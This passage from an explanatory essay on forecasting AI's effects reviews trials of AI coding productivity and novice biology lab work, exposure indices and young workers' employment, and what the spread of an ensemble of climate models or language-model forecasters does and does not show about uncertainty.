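**S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1**

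A negative value means that AI saved time. In the raw data, *S* was 34%, but by the programmers' own forecasts the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. After a correction for this, *S* was 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies the average answers to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a one-hour task |
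|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| The trial | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The experts had a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer. Their errors were largely shared, so averaging 88 forecasts didn't remove them, even though the experts were predicting an average over many tasks.

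The programmers were wrong about the effect of AI, but they were much better at predicting how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. A likely reason is that programmers find out how long each task took when they finish it, but they never do the same task both with and without AI, so they don't find out how much time AI saved them.

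To find out why AI slowed the work, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well.

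In early tests, AI systems working alone on some of the same projects could often get the main function of the code right, but they left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's required style. Such work would pass a benchmark that only checks whether the code runs, but the project's reviewers would send it back. The forecasts therefore went wrong in predicting how useful the systems would be in practice from what they were capable of.

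The result applies to people who know a large, old and demanding codebase very well. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere, and they think AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The study had only 16 participants, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and a true slowdown of 2% would make hardly any practical difference.

### When programmers expected too little

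An earlier trial had nearly the opposite result. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The group with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants underestimated the benefit, putting their own gain at about 35% on average.

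The web server was a small, self-contained task, and participants could see the automatic tests that determined whether it worked. Becker and colleagues add that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. A prediction based on this trial would be reasonable for a company that builds many small, standard programs, but much too high for the projects in METR's trial.

Experiments in companies have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews field experiments in which randomly chosen programmers received AI tools. Some found no significant change in the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepts). Another found a significant increase, though that may not mean more finished products.

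Researchers also disagree about who benefits most. The gain in the Copilot trial was larger for less experienced programmers, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent work in which most of the gains went to experienced ones. It also points out that most field studies observe one AI model for a short time, so a company that relies on such a study has to guess whether the result will hold for the next model.

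### METR's later measurements

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, including ten from the original trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

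METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people.

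Withholding the tasks on which AI helps most lowers the measured saving. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average of 26%. If she withholds 20 of the tasks in the second group, the average saving on the remaining 80 is 20%. For this reason, METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, though it can't say by how much.

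The original participants had forecast a 24% saving, which is well inside the later interval for the ten who returned. They may have been right about the size of the effect but about a year too early. A mistake in timing still matters to an employer, because a company that dismissed a quarter of its programmers in early 2025 would have been short of staff that year.

Surveys give much higher figures than the experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate display of her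 data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed it.

Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also checked the claims of the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

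### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to a METR (2026) note by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial. Results like this raised the concern that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner who gets good answers from AI can do the laboratory work.

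*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

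The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

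Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The researchers had assumed even higher rates, 40% with AI and 19% without, when they chose the size of the trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how the experts and superforecasters later revised their views.

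The trial refutes the forecasters' prediction if it is stated as a difference in success rates, but not if it is stated as a ratio. They expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's counts give a rough 95% interval from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which rules out such a gain. The same forecast put the success rate with AI at 2.25 times the rate without it, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial shows that the work was harder than the forecasters thought and that AI didn't enable large numbers of beginners to do it, but there were too few successes to show that AI made no difference.

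Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the success rate without AI was low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without it. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The group with AI also completed this task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step.

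When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI had no large effect on completing all three tasks.

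The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of use doesn't explain the disappointing result. Those who used AI more were also not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants had trouble turning the answers into laboratory work. On the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

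AI helped novices far more when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy on these tasks differs from success in a laboratory, so this ratio isn't directly comparable with the laboratory one. But a forecaster who assumed that a large gain on computer tasks would carry over to the laboratory would have overestimated the gain there.

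More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it by watching an experienced colleague. The specialists underestimated beginners on this task and overestimated them on the others, which shows how uncertain a prediction can be even before it includes the effect of AI.

### How researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI

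Experiments like these are too expensive to repeat for every occupation. To compare occupations, researchers use an exposure index, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. One widely used index, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, starts from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A person or a language model then rates each task. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts as half exposed if that would require additional software built around the model. The score is

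**β = d + w/2**

where *d* is the share of tasks with direct exposure and *w* is the share that would need the additional software. Suppose a customer service job has 20 tasks. A language model could halve the time for 8 of them directly and for another 6 with additional software, while the last 6 would take as long as before. Then *d* is 0.4, *w* is 0.3, and the score is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55.

This index measures potential, while the Anthropic Economic Index measures actual use by matching people's requests to Claude with the tasks in O*NET. It also separates requests in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. However, it covers only one company's customers, and its scores change as their habits change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ranking draws on data on both potential and actual use.

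In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) indirectly tested whether the indices agree well enough for a forecast, which is hard to judge from the scores alone. They sorted occupations with Eloundou's index, using ratings by GPT-4, then repeated their analysis with several other indices, including one from 2018 and one from 2025. Their main result on young workers held across these indices, so the indices seem to agree on which broad groups of jobs are most exposed. But this agreement is weaker support than the number of indices suggests, because several use the same descriptions of occupations and so may share mistakes.

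The indices agree less on whether people will use AI to replace their own work or to do more, which is the question that matters most to a planner. Two jobs can have the same potential exposure but differ in this respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while it was stable or rising where people mostly work together with AI, especially among experienced workers. An index of potential exposure alone would not have separated the two groups.

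Errors also arise when researchers link scores to real workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP. About 30% of the records had no job title, so the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other records. They also had to translate between two versions of the official occupation list. They report that their descriptive results hardly depend on how they filled the gaps.

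Exposure scores were poor predictors of employment for workers of all ages combined. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6%. It also grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations, by about 4%, so a forecast of job losses based on high scores would have been wrong up to that date. The scores predicted employment much better for workers in their early twenties.

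### The gap in young workers' employment

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The ADP records are among the best early evidence on this, because they cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three. Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed group it grew by about 10%. The ratio is

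**0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81**

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group. Their employment in those jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the other group. The researchers found no comparable gap among older workers.

The gap had been 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points, to 19%, in eleven months. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusted for changes at individual firms. Those earlier figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 15% and 19%.

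Employers reduced young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more, and pay hardly changed. This matters for the planner because customer service is one of the exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, shows that employment fell among young customer service representatives but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones. If her centre follows the same pattern, she would see fewer offers to new recruits long before anyone lost a job.

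Remote work is a rival explanation. Computer-based jobs tend to be both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. Since the pandemic, firms may have become less willing to hire beginners for these jobs because it is harder to train them remotely. That would reduce young people's employment in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect.

The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for whether an occupation can be done from home and, using data from the researchers Lambert and Schindler, for remote work in each occupation. They also argue that remote work would not explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but it could still be one of them. Figures for a whole occupation can't show whether beginners at a particular firm sit beside the people who train them.

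Some other evidence gives less support to the idea that AI had an effect. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for educated workers, or AI may have affected their jobs first, and the payroll records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which come from firms that are larger than average and stayed in the sample throughout.

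The timing gives mixed evidence on whether AI caused the decline. By November 2022, jobs exposed to AI were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline wasn't just a correction of a hiring boom. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is evidence against high rates as the main cause. But SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK from 2022 onwards. A decline that began so early would be hard to attribute to AI, because few employers had changed how they worked by then.

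The pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is what one would expect if AI were replacing some beginners' work, and none of the alternative explanations they tested accounts for all of it. AI is probably part of the reason, but they don't claim to have measured its effect, and nobody can yet say how much of the 19% it explains.

### Why the gap need not raise graduate unemployment

Some commentators doubt that AI has affected young workers at all, because graduate unemployment has not jumped. But a large gap between occupations is compatible with a small change in unemployment. Employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample was only about 2% below its level of November 2022. That figure fits the changes of −11% and +10% if about 57% of these workers were in the more exposed jobs. For every 1,000 young workers at the start:

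1. About 570 were in more exposed jobs, and 11% of those jobs, or 63, disappeared.
2. About 430 were in less exposed jobs, which grew by 10%, or 43.
3. The total fell by 20, or 2%.

If the number of young people who wanted work had stayed the same and all 20 had been looking for a job, unemployment in this age group would have risen by about two percentage points. The increase would have been smaller if some had gone back to university or stopped looking, because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop isn't counted either. Unemployment figures can therefore disprove a prediction of mass joblessness, but they are a poor test of whether AI has closed off particular careers.

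The calculation is rough, because the sample leaves out part-time workers and new firms, and not everyone aged 22 to 25 is a graduate. But it shows why forecasters should say which quantity they are predicting. A prediction of fewer junior jobs in exposed occupations would so far have been right, even though there have been no large losses across the whole workforce.

### Predictions that are still open

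Several predictions about these occupations have deadlines in the future:

| Prediction | Due | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make technical workers' output 2.5 times as valuable (median answer in METR's survey) | March 2027 | Respondents estimate 2 times |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear (Amodei) | 2030 | Employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs is 11% below November 2022 |
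| US employment in radiology will grow by 5% from its 2024 level (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2034 | Hospitals report a shortage |

The survey forecast will be hard to check even in March 2027, because METR has no independent measure of the value of people's work. If the respondents then report a gain of 2.5 times, they will have predicted their own opinion correctly, but their actual output may have changed by a different amount.

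The radiology projection is easier to check. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* notes that the projected growth of 5% is above the 3% average for all occupations. The forecast is cautious compared with growth of about 10% in the past decade, so it could be too low. It could also be too high if Medicare began to pay for scans that no doctor had read, which could happen without any improvement in the software.

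Amodei said that half of the jobs "could" disappear, and he has since argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work, so a smaller loss wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. The 11% decline in employment for young workers in exposed jobs amounts to about 3% a year. For his warning to come true, their employment would have to fall by about 13% a year from mid-2026, reaching half of its November 2022 level by mid-2030. The decline so far is much too slow, though it could speed up if employers begin to dismiss junior staff as well as hiring fewer of them.

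## What the spread of an ensemble measures

Most of these open predictions can't be graded until their deadlines pass, so people often judge a forecast by whether other forecasts agree with it. The planner might ask two more consultants how many agents her support centre will need by the end of 2027, and one might say 135 and the other 145. If all three consultants relied on the same software vendor's figures, the original forecast of 140 would look safer, but she would have learned very little from the extra opinions.

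The three figures form an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same quantity. The ensemble's spread measures how much the forecasts disagree. Using it to measure how wrong they could all be requires further assumptions. Climate scientists have worked with ensembles for decades and have found that these assumptions often fail.

### Three kinds of ensemble

A forecaster makes the simplest ensemble by running one model many times with varied inputs. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, describe two ways climate scientists do this. They can change the starting conditions slightly to see how much the results vary by chance, or change uncertain numbers inside the model, such as those that control clouds. An AI forecaster could similarly run a growth model a thousand times with different doubling times. But if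 growth is exponential in every run, the results can't show the risk that growth will level off. That risk is a case of structural uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model has the right form.

A multi-model ensemble combines models of different forms. Ault (2025), in *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, uses paper aeroplanes to explain how this affects the spread. If one skilled person folds many identical planes and throws them in the same way, their flights differ only by chance. If several friends each fold and throw their own, the flights also differ because of the designs and the throwers.

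The spread of a human panel's forecasts is harder to interpret, because the members' models are mostly in their heads. In the AI Digest survey, for example, some of the spread in the revenue forecasts may have come from people who misread the question. People also influence each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research in which seeing other people's predictions reduced the diversity of opinion and could make the group less accurate. In a Delphi survey, the spread may therefore shrink between rounds even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

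### Reading a spread as a probability

If 18 of 20 models predict that a quantity will pass some level, it is tempting to conclude that there is a 90% chance it will. People also tend to assume that the outcome will almost certainly fall between the lowest forecast and the highest. Both readings depend on at least three premises:

1. The members are a fair sample of all the plausible models.
2. Their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another.
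3. No important process is missing from all of them.

### An ensemble of whatever models exist

Most multi-model climate studies use results from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models. CMIP contains the models that centres had the money and computers to run, and was not designed as a representative sample. Katzenberger and colleagues call it an "ensemble of opportunity". The climate science blog RealClimate (2021) describes the average of the latest generation, CMIP6, as based on a "somewhat arbitrary selection of models" that was still changing as centres added more.

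The selection made a large difference in CMIP6. Climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled, was above 5 °C in 18% of the CMIP6 models, according to *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by researchers. A 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood combined temperature records, evidence from the distant past and studies of physical processes, and gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.9 °C. That range leaves roughly a 5% chance of a higher value, while counting models would have given an estimate more than three times as large.

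The hot models also reproduced past temperatures poorly. In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore moved away from "model democracy", the practice of giving every model equal weight. It combined the results of three studies that weighted models by their agreement with observed temperatures with those of a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity. The projected warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average, depending on emissions.

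The range of climate sensitivity among the models widened from the previous generation to CMIP6, even though scientists had learned more about sensitivity from other evidence, which narrowed the range of plausible values. Anyone who used the models' spread to measure scientists' ignorance would have wrongly concluded that scientists knew less than before.

Katzenberger and colleagues report that how well a model simulates the past is only weakly related to how much change it projects, and they warn that some weighting schemes favour similar models with mainstream results. Removing every model outside the likely range of climate sensitivity would discard 60% of CMIP6, including models that may be useful for questions such as drought. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends keeping all the models and giving the less plausible ones less weight. Later evidence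 also counts against models with low sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025) found in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that these models fail to reproduce the growth in the Earth's energy imbalance that satellites recorded between 2001 and 2023.

### Models with shared code

Even a large ensemble may contain only a few independent members. Several US models and the Canadian, British and Norwegian ones use the same scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds, and the British and Norwegian models also share an ocean model. Some centres submit two or three versions of one model that differ only in resolution or in one added component.

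Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 climate models and sorted them into families. In a summary of their study, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) reports that the three largest families made up about 70% of CMIP6, compared with 52% of the previous generation.

Giving each family the same total weight can change the average considerably. In an ensemble of five models, three closely related models might each have a sensitivity of 5 °C, while two unrelated models have 3 °C and 2.5 °C. The plain average is 4.1 °C, but it falls to (5 + 3 + 2.5)/3 = 3.5 °C if the three related models count as one. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the real models by ancestry, the average sensitivity of CMIP6 fell by about 0.25 °C, while that of the previous generation hardly changed.

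However, models that share code don't always produce similar results. The six CMIP6 models descended from one at Britain's Hadley Centre behaved similarly, and as a group had above-average sensitivity. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, covered a wide range of sensitivities because each centre tunes the shared parts differently. Shared ancestry is therefore a reason to suspect common errors, but readers still have to check the models' results for them.

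### Errors that every member shares

If all the models in an ensemble leave out the same process, adding more models that also omit it won't widen the range to include the truth. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* describes a study in which the best climate models consistently underestimated the Earth's growing energy imbalance. Seiji Yukimoto, who led the study, suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds respond to small particles in the air. If he is right, the models agreed partly because they shared a mistake.

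The heat trend in Western Europe, which only 4 of 273 simulations exceeded, may be another example. If reality were one more simulation from the same pool, it would have a 5 in 274 chance, or less than 2%, of ranking fifth or higher. This makes the trend look slightly more surprising than it is, because researchers pay attention to a region when its trend is unusual. The calculation also can't show whether the models lack a process or the trend is a rare natural fluctuation.

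The climate scientist Saravanan calls the spread between models their precision and the true error their accuracy. Precision is easy to calculate from the models alone, but accuracy requires observations. Saravanan gives the example of the tropical Pacific, where the models got the temperature trend wrong. A better model may be more credible even if it is less precise, Saravanan argues, so the spread could grow as the science improves.

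According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the CMIP6 average warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years because of the hot models. Comparing the models only with each other could not have shown this. The difference from observations can also reflect chance variation in the real climate, as well as model error.

### Natural variability, models and scenarios

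Climate scientists divide the uncertainty in a projection into three parts. Natural variability is the chance movement of the climate from year to year and decade to decade. Model uncertainty comes from the different ways in which models represent physical processes. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much people will emit. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton introduced a widely used method for estimating the parts in 2009, which Katzenberger and colleagues describe:

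1. Fit a smooth curve to each model's projection. The scatter around the curves estimates natural variability.
2. Compare the curves from different models for the same emissions. Their variance estimates model uncertainty.
3. Average the models separately for each emissions scenario. The variance between these averages estimates scenario uncertainty.

With a smooth curve, a slow natural swing can be mistaken for a lasting trend. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses many runs of each model, started from different conditions. Averaging the runs of one model removes most of the chance variation, so the differences between those averages are a cleaner measure of model uncertainty. But both methods estimate model uncertainty from disagreement between models, so an error that all the models share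 doesn't appear in any of the three parts.

The largest source of spread depends on how far ahead the projection goes. According to *Uncertainty*, a guide from the Californian climate data service Cal-Adapt, natural variability matters most in the first decade, differences between models from 10 to 40 years, and emissions after that. Natural variability's share can fall just because the total grows. If its variance stays at 0.04 while the total variance grows from 0.05 to 1, its share drops from 80% to 4%.

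The shares also differ by place and by variable. Cal-Adapt's *Model Uncertainty* (2026) shows that, for 3 °C of global warming, the warmest and coolest models can differ by more than 2 °C in California's Sierra Nevada but differ less on the coast. In western North America, every model predicts warming, but only some predict more rain and snowfall. The models have improved, but Flavio Lehner told Ault that the spread in regional projections is "about the same" as it was two generations of models ago. He said water managers now plan for the whole range instead of waiting for the models to converge.

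The uncertainty in a forecast for the planner's centre probably has similar parts, though nobody has measured their shares. Resignations and busy days will cause most of the uncertainty about next month. Over a year or two, more of it will come from not knowing how well the software will work. Further ahead, much will depend on what the company and its clients decide. Each possible decision needs a separate forecast. If the centre would need 140 agents with the software and 196 without it, the average of 168 would be wrong in both cases.

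### The law of total variance

A narrow spread can also hide uncertainty that the members themselves acknowledge. Imagine that three forecasters predict next year's productivity growth. Their central forecasts are 2%, 2.5% and 3%, and each gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If a reader trusts the three equally, the law of total variance gives the variance of the outcome:

**total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their central forecasts**

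1. Each forecaster's own variance is 1.5² = 2.25, so the average is also 2.25.
2. The central forecasts differ from their mean of 2.5 by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.17, which is a standard deviation of 0.4.
3. The total variance is 2.25 + 0.17 = 2.42, which is a standard deviation of 1.55.

Disagreement between the forecasters makes up only 7% of the total variance. If each forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, growth has only about a one-in-four chance of falling between 2% and 3%. Someone who saw only the three central forecasts might have thought growth was nearly certain to fall in that range.

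The law combines only the uncertainty that the forecasters state, so it misses anything they have all left out. Suppose none has considered a possible energy shock, whose effect on growth has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If this effect is unrelated to the other errors, it adds 4 to the variance and raises the standard deviation of the outcome to about 2.5, but the three central forecasts still differ by only 0.4.

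A spread can also be too wide. If hundreds of amateurs answer a question carelessly, their answers may vary widely even though the average is quite accurate. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that the range of a climate ensemble may be too broad if the models have large and varied errors, and too narrow if they are very similar or omit uncertain processes. The spread therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the uncertainty.

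### Why economists are cautious about disagreement

Economists have long used disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty, because surveys of central forecasts are easy to find and often go back decades. *Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2023), a review of such measures, cites Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng's 2010 research in support of the practice. Lahiri and Sheng separated the shocks that affect all forecasters from those specific to each one. In their analysis, total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the uncertainty about the common shocks. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable substitute for total uncertainty when common shocks are small and steady, as they might be over a few calm months, but a poor one before a financial crisis or a new training method that raises AI scores everywhere.

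Even forecasters who never speak to each other have correlated errors, because everyone's error is measured against the same outcome. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome:

**correlation of errors = variance of the outcome / (variance of the outcome + variance of the forecasts)**

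If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25) = 0.9. Even though the forecasters have not copied each other, a surprise in the outcome will make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction.

Asking forecasters for their own ranges helps, but those ranges also need careful interpretation. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) studies a European Central Bank survey in which professional forecasters assign probabilities to different levels of inflation. The variance of their answers was flat for central forecasts below the bank's target and grew as central forecasts rose further above it. A wider range therefore doesn't always mean that a forecaster knows less.

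Something similar can happen with AI forecasts. A person who expects a time horizon of 100 hours, within a factor of two either way, has a range of 50 to 200 hours. Someone who expects 10 hours with the same factor has a range of 5 to 20 hours. The first range is ten times as wide in hours, though both people are equally unsure in proportional terms.

### Panels of language models

Anyone can now assemble a panel cheaply by asking several language models the same question. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was about as accurate as that of 925 people. The test used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. If someone treats agreement among the models as confirmation, it also matters a great deal whether the models make different mistakes.

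*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament to compare four leading models and one trained specifically to forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and the specialised model differed more from the rest. The researchers then tried every combination of five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one model.

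The best combination had two forecasts from the specialised model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without Grok 4, the best remaining combination scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, so most of its value came from its forecasts differing from those of the other models. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no error ranges, so the exact differences are uncertain.

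Aitchison and colleagues also present an identity that shows exactly what the spread does measure. For an average of several forecasts,

**squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the members**

If three members of an ensemble give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.007, the variance of the three forecasts. If the event doesn't happen, the members' squared errors average 0.497 and the average forecast has a squared error of 0.49, so the difference is again 0.007. The variance measures how much averaging reduces the squared error, but not whether 70% was a good forecast.

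However, Aitchison and colleagues measured how similar the models' probabilities were, not their errors, and two excellent forecasters would also give similar probabilities. Spiro measured errors directly, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions that had already closed. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, three forecasts with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

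That correlation is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it appears. If an event happens half the time, its outcome, scored as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters who independently chose random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors with a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The comparison with people is meaningful only if researchers calculated both figures in the same way.

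All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so asking all of them would not have removed this bias. Some models may have learned the answers in training, though Spiro found nearly the same correlation after removing the questions where this seemed likely. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

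Models can agree on wrong answers even to questions whose answers are already known. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote often did not.

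### When agreement should raise confidence

None of this makes agreement worthless. If several methods would go wrong for different reasons, they are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose a method predicts that software will settle most of a centre's calls 80% of the time when this is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after one positive result. Three positive results from independent methods justify

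**0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 89%**

But if the other two methods only repeat the first one's calculation, the right figure is still 67%.

The review of climate sensitivity is a good example of agreement that adds evidence. A mistake in reconstructing ice-age temperatures has little to do with a mistake in a modern thermometer record or in a study of clouds, so Sherwood and colleagues could narrow the range by combining the three kinds of evidence. There were many hot models, but their number wasn't separate evidence for high sensitivity.

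Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they also had a real chance to disagree. Climate models agree closely about the years before 2015, but their developers had tuned them to the same observations, so this agreement is weak evidence about the future. Similarly, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon use different statistics, but they score many of the same models on tests with checkable answers. If both rise quickly, we can be more confident that models are improving on such tests, but we learn much less about how they would perform in a call centre.

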